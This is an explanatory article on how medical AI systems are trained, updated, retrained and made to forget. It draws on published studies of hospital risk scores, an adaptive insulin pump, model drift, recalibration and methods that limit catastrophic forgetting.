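# How health AI systems learn, update and unlearn, and how to make the changes predictable

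## What learning, updating and unlearning mean in a medical AI system

A medical AI system is software that uses patterns in past medical data to help care for patients, for example by estimating a risk, reading a scan, drafting a note or setting a dose. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. The maker can later retrain the model on newer records, a hospital can tune it to its own patients, and a few devices keep adjusting themselves while a patient wears them. An update is any change to a deployed system that can alter its outputs, including a new alarm threshold, a reworded prompt or a different underlying model. Unlearning is the attempt to remove something the system has learned, such as a patient's records or medical knowledge that has turned out to be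 wrong.

### One hospital score, from training to alarm

eCART is a program that hospitals connect to their electronic health records to find ward patients who are about to deteriorate, meaning that they will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The company AgileMD sells it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared version 5 in June 2024. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, described how they built and tested that version. AgileMD appears among the authors' affiliations.

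The model takes 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and recent trends, and returns a score from 0 to 100. It is made up of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (was the highest respiratory rate of the past day above some value?) that ends in a small adjustment to the patient's estimated risk. The model's parameters are the choice of questions, the cut-off values and the sizes of the adjustments. A training algorithm set them using the records of 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals between 2006 and 2022, adding trees one at a time so that each reduced the error left by the earlier ones. The team divided every stay into eight-hour blocks and trained the model to predict, from the data at the start of a block, whether the patient would deteriorate before its end. Because deterioration is rare, they discarded uneventful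 blocks until half of the remaining training examples were ones in which the patient deteriorated.

A hospital also needs a decision threshold, the score at which it acts. eCART's defaults are 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. The FDA's clearance summary, reproduced by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, reports a retrospective test on past admissions to 21 hospitals outside Illinois. About 13 of every 1,000 scores in that test preceded a deterioration. At a threshold of 93, the program flags about 75 of every 1,000 scores, including 7 of those 13. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 51.8%, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged, is 93.1%. Still, 91% of the flags are false alarms because non-cases far outnumber cases. At a threshold of 97, the program flags about 36 scores and catches 5 of the 13. Moving the threshold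 therefore changes which patients get a nurse's attention without changing any of the program's parameters.

The AUROC measures ranking and needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random case higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the retrospective test, eCARTv5 reached 0.834 and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can work out by hand, reached 0.766. Machine learning does not guarantee such a lead. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier eCART study, compared scores across 362,926 hospital encounters, and NEWS beat two AI scores other than eCART.

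Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of all the scores that stand for a 10% risk, about 10% should precede a deterioration. In their prospective test, on new admissions to the same 21 hospitals, Churpek and colleagues found close agreement at low scores and too little predicted risk at high ones. They give a calibration intercept of 0.36 and a slope of 1.07, which on the usual reading describe a line:

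log-odds of observed risk = 0.36 + 1.07 × log-odds of predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. With this model's values, patients with a predicted risk of 1% have an observed risk of about 1%, but those with a predicted risk of 10% have an observed risk of about 12%, and those with a predicted risk of 30% have one of about 37%. The AUROC is unaffected by this underestimation because the patients' ranking stays the same.

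One measure can also fall over time while another stays almost the same. Between the retrospective and the prospective test, the AUROC hardly moved, from 0.834 to 0.828, but sensitivity at the high-risk threshold fell from 38.6% to 33.7%, even though nobody had changed the model. Some of the gap may come from the way data arrive. For 162,335 admissions, the team compared the live scores with scores calculated afterwards from the stored records. The live scores ranked patients slightly worse (0.817 against 0.825), perhaps because staff had since corrected values or backdated vital signs. None of these figures shows that patients do better, because that also depends on whether the alarm prompts an action that helps, as the paper acknowledges.

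### Four ways to run a model

A locked model keeps the same parameters while it is in use. *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice* (Lee and Lee, 2020) reported that every medical AI algorithm the FDA had approved by then was locked. eCARTv5 fits this pattern. Its developers trained it before testing it, and an unofficial copy of the FDA's data, *K233253 eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)*, shows no authorised predetermined change control plan, which would give the maker advance permission to alter the device without a new application.

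Makers can also retrain in batches and release the results as numbered versions, each locked until the next. The eCART group built version 2 in 2014 from 269,999 admissions, using logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs. On the retrospective test patients it reached an AUROC of 0.775, well below version 5. Version 5 used newer data, but it also added decision trees and trends in vital signs, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

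In a third arrangement, each hospital adapts its own copy of the model. *Software as a Medical Device*, a handbook from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes one way to do this. The maker hands over a trained model, the local copy learns offline from local data, and a person checks the result before putting it into clinical use. That person can also restore an earlier state or the factory defaults. The sepsis model from Epic Systems, the electronic-records company, shows why a hospital might want this. More than half of US hospitals use the model, and according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. Epic told TechTarget that its current sepsis model has built-in localization capabilities,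 but this doesn't show how many hospitals use them.

Finally, a model can keep learning during use. Many authors reserve the term "continual learning" for this, although it also covers training in successive steps between releases. Lee and Lee describe where the feedback would come from. For a diagnostic model, experts would have to label each new case by hand. For a model that predicts death within three months, each prediction could simply be checked against the outcome three months later. A model that chooses treatments would also learn from outcomes, but its choices would have helped cause them, and a faulty intermediate state of the model could harm patients.

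| Arrangement | When parameters change | Same model at every site? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Never during use | Yes | eCARTv5 |
| Retrained in versions | At each release | Yes, once every site has installed it | eCARTv2 to eCARTv5 |
| Adapted by site | When a site retunes its copy | No | Epic's current sepsis model |
| Learning during use | Continually | Only if the copies pool what they learn | iLet insulin software |

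### Change over time and difference between sites

The third column of the table matters as much as the second, though regulators have mostly worried about the second. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) distinguishes "diachronic evolution", the change in one system over time, from "synchronic variation", the difference between copies of that system at different sites at the same time. If each copy learns from the patients at its own site, the same patient's data will eventually produce different outputs in different hospitals.

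This makes oversight more work because regulators would have to monitor every copy instead of a single product, and the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one goes badly wrong. A doctor who works in two hospitals would have to judge two systems with the same name. Data poisoning, the deliberate feeding of false data to a model, also becomes more harmful because an attack on a learning model can corrupt all its later outputs, rather than single outputs as in a locked model.

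One remedy is federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model together while their data stay on site, so every copy learns from the same pool. Hatherley and Sparrow do not think this fully solves the problem. Many hospitals could not afford the computing infrastructure, and if each site first has to convert its data into a common format, the conversion can bring the differences back. Implanted devices would have to send and receive updates, which would expose them to hacking. A harder trade-off is that a model that suits all hospitals on average may serve one hospital's unusual patients worse than a local model would.

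Locking the parameters keeps a model the same across sites and over time, but its performance can still vary. In a retrospective test in three health systems, the same eCARTv5 model had an AUROC of 0.872 in one system and 0.807 in another. It also did better on admissions from 2020 to 2023 (0.849) than on those from 2009 to 2019 (0.824). Patients, practice and record-keeping differ between places and years regardless of what the maker does.

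### What regulators have allowed

Locked models and versioned releases make up most of what regulators have authorised. A Canadian health-technology review from spring 2022 found that Canada had not yet authorised any device whose AI keeps learning in use. China's national regulator explicitly prohibits adaptive learning while a device is in clinical use and requires the algorithm to be locked, so that identical inputs give identical results, according to Liu and Yu (2026) in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

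Chinese makers can still issue new versions. A change to the algorithm normally counts as major and needs a new review. If a maker has only added training data, the change is major when performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise the maker can handle it through its own quality system. Under this test, an improvement can trigger a review as well as a decline. Significance also depends on the size of the test set, so a trivial difference may count as major if the test set is large, and a serious one may go undetected if it is small.

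### An insulin device that adapts to its user

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, is an insulin pump with dosing software for people with type 1 diabetes. The FDA has permitted it to learn during use. In the clearance record, the FDA (2023) describes algorithms that continually adapt to the user's needs and allow "lifelong adaptive learning". The agency calls them adaptive control algorithms and does not use the term AI, which may be one reason why surveys of medical AI found only locked products.

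The software needs only the user's body weight to start. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor and calculates a dose. Three controllers run in parallel. One adapts the background ("basal") insulin, one adds corrections when glucose is high, and one sets the dose for a meal. The user does not count carbohydrates but announces each meal as usual, more than usual or less than usual, and over time the software learns a dose for each kind of announcement.

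Everything it learns has to fit within fixed limits:

- a basal rate between 0 and 11.5 units an hour
- at most 3 units for an automatic correction from a sensor reading, or 6 from a fingerstick reading when the sensor is offline
- at most 24 units for a meal, and 30 units for any single dose
- a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL

These limits are wide. According to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* (Marks, Chu and colleagues, 2025), the iLet starts by assuming a need of 0.6 units of insulin per kilogram a day, or about 54 units for a person who weighs 200 pounds. The maximum basal rate, sustained for a day, would deliver 276 units. The caps rule out only the most extreme doses, so the system has to rely on constant glucose readings to adjust doses within them.

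Evidence that they do comes from a randomised trial that compared the iLet with participants' usual care in 440 adults and children at 16 US sites. The FDA summary concludes that the device was safe by that comparison. There were two cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin, after infusion sets failed. The trial tested the process of adaptation in many people, which is the right thing to test when every user ends up with different settings. It lasted only 13 weeks, although the learning is meant to be lifelong.

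The way the device learns has not changed. The new version of the pump that the FDA (2026) cleared in April 2026 still used the dosing software the agency had cleared in September 2023, with the same basal limits. The pump's change control plan covers additional types of insulin but not changes to the learning algorithm.

What the iLet has learned can also become dangerous when a user changes insulin. Some people with high insulin needs switch off-label to double-strength insulin. The pump keeps delivering the volumes it learned with the weaker insulin, which now contain twice the dose. Marks and colleagues therefore call a factory reset vital before the switch. The reset deletes the dosing history and everything the algorithm has learned, and the user starts again by entering a body weight, in this case half their real weight. Medtronic's 780G, another adaptive pump, allows only one such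 reset in its lifetime and then needs 48 hours of manual use before automation can resume.

### Taking something out of a model

A factory reset is the crudest form of unlearning. It works for the iLet because the device has learned from one person, who loses only their own settings. A hospital model such as eCART, which was trained on 901,491 admissions, cannot be reset for one patient. If a patient asked for their data to be removed, deleting their record from the database would not change the model, because the cut-off values in its trees came from all the admissions together and no parameter belongs to a single patient.

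Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. The natural standard for judging the result is the model that the same training would have produced without those data. Engineers call the data to remove the "forget set" and the data to keep the "retain set".

Replacing a wrong or outdated fact is often called unlearning too, but it is a different task from removing a patient's record. For example, a language model may recommend a drug dose that a guideline has since lowered. The old dose may come from thousands of textbooks and web pages, so there is no clearly defined set of training data to forget, and erasing the old dose would not supply the new one. The correction should change every answer that depends on the dose, even indirectly, without altering other information about the drug. Removing one patient's record should hardly change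 the model's answers, so a tester has to look for traces of the record instead.

### What makes a change predictable

A change to a medical AI system is predictable to the extent that its maker can set limits on its effects in advance, measure them before release and reverse them afterwards. The maker does not need to understand the system fully. For example, nobody can foresee which basal rate an iLet will settle on for a given user, but the rate will not exceed 11.5 units an hour.

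For a versioned model, developers can rely mainly on measurement, because they can test each finished version before it is used on patients. A model that learns during use has no such stage, since each new state goes straight into service. Lee and Lee point out that when such a model also steers treatment, there is no separate dataset on which to check its safety. Developers then have to rely more on bounds and reversal, but resetting the model or restoring an older version does not undo the doses that patients have already received under the faulty version.

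## How models go out of date and how often to retrain them

A locked model goes out of date as patients, medical practice and record-keeping come to differ from the data its developers trained it on, a process called drift. The maker can retrain the model on newer records, but sometimes it is better to correct the model's outputs, repair the data it receives or leave the model unchanged.

### Three kinds of drift

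A risk model estimates P(y | X), the probability of an outcome y given the model's inputs X. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the view of an expert group hosted by the UK's medical device regulator. It distinguishes three kinds of drift, depending on which probability differs between an earlier and a later batch of data.

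- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. In one breast-screening evaluation, a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images, and the recall rate tripled although nobody had changed the AI.
- Target drift is a change in P(y), the frequency of the outcome. Pneumonia became much more common during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y | X), the outcome to expect from the same inputs. Once vaccination began, a COVID-19 patient with a given age and symptoms was less likely to die, and a model with no input for vaccination could not take this into account.

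One event can cause more than one kind of drift. Vaccination also made the disease rarer, which is target drift. A model can itself cause drift by changing the care that patients receive. The kind of drift also depends on how a model uses a variable. When hospitals moved from the ICD-9 list of diagnosis codes to ICD-10, the change caused concept drift for models that predicted a coded diagnosis, because the definition of the outcome had changed, and covariate drift for models that used the codes as inputs. Any of the three kinds can reduce accuracy, so a fall in accuracy isn't enough to identify which one occurred.

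### Why calibration usually suffers first

Suppose that a disease becomes rarer, but people with and without it look the same in the records as before. Bayes' rule splits a patient's risk into two parts:

log-odds of disease given X = log [P(X | disease) / P(X | no disease)] + log-odds of disease in the population

Only the last term changes, and it changes by the same amount for everyone. If prevalence halves from 10% to 5%, every patient's log-odds fall by 0.75, and a risk of 20% becomes about 11%. An old model will overestimate everyone's risk but still rank patients in the right order, so the problem will not show up in its AUROC.

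Real models often behave much like this. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. It had gone from overestimating risk about 1.4-fold to about 2.7-fold, while its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

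Ranking can also get worse. In *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning*, Wiesmann, Enders and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict antibiotic resistance from a bacterium's mass spectrum, a profile of its molecules. They used samples collected at a German hospital in 2023. Within 18 months the AUROC had fallen by 0.10 for oxacillin resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus* and by 0.19 for ciprofloxacin resistance in *E. coli*. The share of resistant samples had hardly changed for either, so target drift cannot be the reason. New strains with different spectra may have caused the decline, which would be concept drift, but the laboratory also used several versions of the spectrometer's software over the period, which may have altered the inputs.

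### A sepsis model and a change of codes

The best-known demonstration of drift in a hospital model is *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022). The team worked with the news outlet STAT to imitate two commercial products that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One product came from Epic Systems and the other from a smaller company, Dascena. Their code was secret, so the team built its own models from the inputs the products were known to use. The data came from about 50,000 patients treated from 2008 to 2019 and recorded in MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Each model used 24 hours of data to predict whether sepsis would begin six hours later. The team trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and from three later periods.

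A recurrent neural network (a model that reads the hours in sequence) given Epic's inputs had an AUROC of 0.729 in the first period, 0.723 in the second, 0.578 in the third and 0.525 in the last, which is barely better than chance. When the same kind of network was given Dascena's inputs (six vital signs and the patient's age), its AUROC fell only from 0.723 to 0.707.

Epic's list includes past diagnoses, and the hospital had switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015. A network trained on the old codes could not use the new ones. When the team retrained the network without the coded diagnoses, its AUROC fell less over time, from 0.716 to 0.671. Yang and colleagues therefore call the switch a major cause of the decline. That holds for the network but not for the simpler logistic regression model, whose AUROC fell by 0.08 with or without the codes.

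Staff were also taking fewer microbiology samples early in a patient's stay. The study's definition of sepsis requires a suspicion of infection, identified by orders for antibiotics and microbiology samples, so the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. The change in testing habits had altered the outcome that the models were supposed to predict.

Mixing the years and splitting the patients at random, a common way of testing models, would have missed all this. In that test, the network with Epic's inputs scored 0.787. The experiment does not show how Epic's own product performed, and it left out any retraining a hospital might have done.

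### Ten retraining schedules at a children's hospital

Two simulations from Perth, Western Australia, tested retraining. In both, the researchers replayed past emergency visits in order and had a model estimate each patient's probability of admission at triage, the nurse's first assessment. These probabilities add up to a forecast of the beds needed. For example, three patients with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 make 1.2 expected admissions. The bed error is the gap between the forecast and actual number of admissions per day, and it mainly reflects calibration.

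*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used data from 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital, which admitted about 38 emergency patients a day. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data, then tested ten retraining schedules over the next five years, from July 2019 to June 2024.

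| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Mean bed error | Median bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Every two weeks | 0.843 | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 | 2.15 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 | 2.96 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 | 2.82 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 | 4.50 |
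| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 | 8.06 |

The AUROC of the model that the team never retrained fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.838, and the bed error improved from 2.47 to 1.78. Most of the static model's decline came after January 2022, around Western Australia's first large wave of COVID-19, when the model began to predict too few admissions.

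Among the schedules of up to six months, the medians are much closer together than the means. In a typical week, a model retrained every two months did about as well as one retrained every week, so much of the extra error on the less frequent schedules came from a minority of bad weeks. Even the model retrained weekly had bad spells. Its worst quarter was July to September 2021, when daily visits varied most and its bed error was 5.01.

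Williams and colleagues conclude that monthly retraining is enough and call it non-inferior to weekly retraining. Their test found no significant difference between the two, which is weaker evidence than ruling out a loss larger than a stated size. They also note that monthly retraining needs a quarter of the computing, but a full run took only about five minutes on their hardware. A stronger reason to prefer monthly retraining is that people have only 12 new versions to check each year instead of 52.

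### Why quarterly retraining did no better than half-yearly

For the second simulation, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used 589,310 visits to a general hospital that treats both adults and children. They trained a decision-tree model on 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the following six years. Without retraining, its mean AUROC was 0.875 and its bed error 7.42. Half-yearly retraining gave 0.893 and 4.02, and quarterly retraining 0.892 and 4.48. (The abstract swaps the two bed errors.)

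This result conflicts less with the first than it seems to, because quarterly retraining did not beat half-yearly retraining at the children's hospital either. The gains there came from retraining at least every two months, which the general-hospital study did not test.

The team also estimated the effect of the extra retraining separately. The quarterly version of the model had fresher training data only in the second and fourth quarters of each year, since both versions had been trained on the same data before the first and third. The extra retraining changed the bed error by an estimated 0.12 beds, with a 95% interval that reached 0.71 in one direction and 0.46 in the other. The overall gap of 0.46 beds between the schedules must therefore have been about as large when the training data were the same, so it probably arose by chance.

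New data also had little weight in this study, because the training set kept growing and never dropped old visits. By early 2023 it held more than 510,000 visits, and another quarter added about 19,000, less than 4% of the total. Williams and colleagues note that a large but recent shift can remain underrepresented in such a set. The bed error of both retrained models rose slowly over the six years. The children's-hospital team describes its design as a rolling window, which normally means the oldest records drop out.

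A short window of recent data follows rapid change but may contain too few patients to fit a model, as *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, explains. The study used the latest 2,000 patients.

The two teams also measured bed error differently. The general-hospital team averaged the daily differences over each quarter. Its error on the training data was only 0.04 beds a day, which suggests that overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. This kind of average can hide a few bad weeks, and frequent retraining had helped the children's hospital most in its bad weeks.

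### When the data feed is at fault

A fault in the data supply can look like drift. The Mayo Clinic runs a model called Control Tower that estimates which inpatients need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model's team noticed a gradual decline in troponin tests, which detect heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin that was not in the training data, so the model no longer received those results. The team linked the new code to the old input and did not need to retrain the model.

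Retraining would have been the wrong remedy because the new version would have learned from records in which many troponin results were missing. It might have given the test less weight, then become inaccurate again once somebody repaired the feed. The team's rule is to find and fix such upstream errors before considering retraining. The team also logged a restructured table of diagnosis codes that broke a query, an expired server certificate and a database that stopped responding during its nightly refresh. None of these is evidence that the model is out of date. Even real drift may need no response if the input that has shifted hardly affects the predictions.

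### Recalibration instead of retraining

If a model still ranks patients well but its risks are too high or too low, the maker can correct the risks and leave the rest of the model alone. The usual method is logistic recalibration, which *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* sets out along with more extensive kinds of update:

log-odds of corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of original risk

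An analyst estimates the intercept a and the slope b from recent patients whose outcomes are known. The intercept moves all risks up or down. With a = −0.266 and b = 1, a predicted risk of 20% becomes 16%. The slope changes how far apart the risks are. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, predictions of 10% and 90% become 25% and 75%. The AUROC doesn't change as long as b is positive.

The intercept of −0.266 comes from Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a score from US school students' answers to a 2015 survey and applied it to four later surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but in 2017 the number of students who reported a suicide attempt was only 82.5% of the number the score predicted. They then updated the score with samples of different sizes from each later survey, repeating every comparison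 50 times.

With 250 new records, of which only about 19 to 27 involved an attempt, refitting the whole model lowered its AUROC by about 0.04. Correcting only the intercept gave better results than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 records, the intercept correction met the team's standard for good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. The intercept is a single number, so it can be estimated from far fewer cases than a full set of coefficients. Similarly, in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to match it.

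An unnecessary update can make a model worse. In 2021 the suicide score was already well calibrated, and updating it from small samples mostly added random error. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, when the event rate was constant, every updating method produced worse calibration than leaving the model alone.

Recalibration cannot restore a model's lost ability to rank cases, so it would not have repaired the German resistance models or reversed the fall in AUROC at Perth Children's Hospital. But it might have removed much of the error in that hospital's bed predictions, because the static model's main fault was predicting too few admissions. Neither Perth study tested recalibration alone, so it is unknown how much of the benefit required full retraining.

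### The missing science of retraining

In practice, developers choose retraining schedules largely by judgement. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets out a protocol for a tool that screens for resistant *Klebsiella* bacteria. The developers will retrain the tool every six months, and immediately if any of four measures of correct classification falls below a preset level. The four measures do not cover calibration, which tends to fail first.

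Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, argue that academic medicine does not systematically study how to retrain and maintain models. Researchers expect to win grants and publish papers by building new models rather than maintaining old ones, and companies that maintain models do not share what they learn. Basic questions therefore remain open, including how many new cases are needed for retraining, how far a model's performance should decline before it is retrained, and whether retraining helps some groups of patients at the expense of others.

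The authors ran into the first of these in their own work. A model that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, was trained on scans of healthy eyes and failed on eyes with macular degeneration. They had no established way to tell how many diseased scans experts needed to label, or how to keep the retrained model from losing its ability to work on healthy eyes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

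Ong and colleagues go further and say that all models will need some form of retraining to remain useful and safe. The evidence for this is mixed. Ma and colleagues cite a study of suicide-risk models across about 13.1 million later visits, in which discrimination and calibration stayed stable and annual redevelopment brought no consistent advantage. The complaint about missing research is easier to support. The two Perth simulations came from overlapping teams and concerned the same prediction, but they used different schedules, training windows and measures of error. Another hospital could not work out from them how often to retrain its own model.

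## How training on new data erases old abilities, and how to limit it

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on new data. It mainly affects neural networks that are trained further from their existing parameters, and Ong and colleagues had to guard against it when retraining their choroid model. A maker that still has all the old records can avoid it by training on old and new data together, as the general-hospital team in Perth did. Often that isn't possible. Hospitals may refuse to let records leave their systems, the maker may have had to delete them, or the model may be so large that retraining it on everything costs too much.

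### Why a gradient step can undo earlier learning

A network's loss is a number that measures how badly its outputs fit a set of examples. The training program takes a small batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small increase in each parameter. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch.

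Each training step depends only on the examples in the current batch, but it changes parameters that the model also uses for other cases. If the batches contain both healthy and diseased eyes, some examples push a shared parameter up and others push it down until it settles at a value that works for both. If healthy eyes disappear from the training data, no examples push the parameter back toward a value that works for them.

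Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, give a test for this conflict. Let g be the gradient of the loss on new cases and h the gradient of the loss on old ones. After a small step of size η on the new cases:

change in old loss ≈ −η × (g · h)

Here g · h means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding the results. If a model has two parameters, with g = (1, 2) and h = (1, −1), the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so a step of size 0.1 raises the old loss by about 0.1. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) notes that such theories predict which combinations of tasks will cause forgetting but do not explain what happens to the network's internal representations.

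The order of the training data alone can cause severe forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 20 different angles. When they shuffled all the angles together and made five passes through the data, the network classified 89% of test digits correctly. When they trained it on one angle at a time, with five passes for each, it classified 43% correctly. With one pass for each angle, it classified 53% correctly, so longer training on each new angle made the forgetting worse.

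A model can forget much less when the new data are for the same prediction task as the old. Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, trained a network to predict sepsis four hours ahead, using data from 104,322 intensive-care patients at four US hospital systems in turn. After ordinary fine-tuning on all four, its AUROC for the second system's patients had fallen from 0.93 to 0.90. The share of alarms that were correct fell more, from 37.3% to 31.3% at the first system, with the threshold fixed at the level that had caught 80% of cases there.

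### Measuring what a model has lost

Suppose a test set has 900 images of a common condition and 100 of a rare one, and a model classifies 90% of each correctly. After an update, it classifies 94% of the common images correctly but only 60% of the rare ones. Its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 90.6%, although it now misclassifies four times as many rare cases.

A forgetting measure therefore needs a separate result for each task, where a task can be a hospital, a scanner type or a group of patients. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare the best past accuracy with the present one. If a(l, j) is the accuracy on task j after training stage l, then:

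forgetting of task j after stage k = max over l < k of a(l, j) − a(k, j)

If accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after four successive training stages, forgetting is the drop from the highest accuracy to the final one, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A related measure, backward transfer, is the final accuracy minus the accuracy just after the model learned the task. Here it is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which leaves out the temporary improvement to 0.8. Backward transfer is negative when the model has forgotten and positive when later training has helped.

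A model that never changes shows no forgetting, so Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, the failure to learn something new. To calculate it, they train a reference model on all the data together, then subtract the updated model's accuracy on the new task from the reference model's accuracy on that task. Methods that reduce forgetting usually increase intransigence.

All these measures require test cases from every earlier task, so a maker needs some old patient records to find out what the model has lost, even if it can train the model without them.

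### Replaying old cases

With replay, the maker keeps some old cases and mixes them into the new training batches. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), instead uses the stored cases to constrain each training step. Before each step, GEM calculates h from the stored cases. If g · h is negative, it replaces g with the nearest direction that does not conflict with h. In the example above, (1, 2) becomes (1.5, 1.5). A small step based on this direction still lowers the new loss and leaves the old loss roughly unchanged. On a benchmark of 100 kinds of object, learned five at a time, increasing the memory from 200 to 5,120 images raised GEM's accuracy from 49% to 65%.

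Language models may need to replay only a small share of their original training data. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which describes training on Brazil's official clinical guidelines, cites evidence that replaying even 1% can prevent forgetting. It also cites work suggesting that some apparent forgetting is lost alignment, meaning that training has changed the model's behavior without erasing its knowledge.

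Replay takes computing time, and in medicine it also makes privacy harder to protect. The maker has to keep patients' records for as long as it updates the model, protect them from theft and find them if a patient asks for deletion. Protecting a model against forgetting can also make it harder to delete data from the model accurately, according to the theoretical work in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026).

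Several methods avoid storing raw records. Generative replay trains a second model to produce artificial cases that resemble the old ones, but *Drift-Conditioned Structural Replay for Continual Cardiac Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) points out that the maker must also train and maintain that model. Prototypes summarise a class of images in the network's internal representation, and *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) mentions them as a way to save memory and reduce the privacy risk.

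Amrollahi and colleagues passed the outputs of their network's first layer, rather than patient records, from hospital to hospital. They froze that layer after training at the first hospital so that the stored outputs stayed compatible with the network, and they penalised changes to important parameters. After training at all four hospital systems, the AUROC at the second was still 0.93, and the share of correct alarms at the first had risen to 39.3%. The stored outputs still came from individual patients' records, so how well they protect privacy depends on how hard it is to reconstruct a record from them.

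### Penalising changes to important parameters

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no stored cases. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss on the new data:

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

θ_i is the current value of parameter i, and θ*_i is its value after the old training. F_i is the parameter's importance to the old task, measured by its Fisher information. This is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It is large if a small change in the parameter alters the model's predictions on old cases a lot. λ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important parameters.

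Take a single parameter with an old optimum of 0, a new loss of ½(θ − 1)² and λ = 1. Without the penalty, training would move it to 1. With the penalty, the total loss is ½(θ − 1)² + ½Fθ², which is lowest where its slope is zero:

(θ − 1) + Fθ = 0, so θ = 1/(1 + F)

If the old task depends heavily on the parameter and F = 4, the parameter moves only to 0.2. If F = 0.1, it moves to about 0.91, almost as far as it would if trained on the new data alone.

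An equal penalty on every parameter works less well in theory. If both parameters had the average importance of 2.05, both would move to about 0.33. The important one would move further than before, and the unimportant one would stop far short of the value that best fits the new data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this in a series of tasks that each scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed pattern. An equal penalty protected the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly, whereas EWC preserved the first and let the network learn the second well. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, likewise found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

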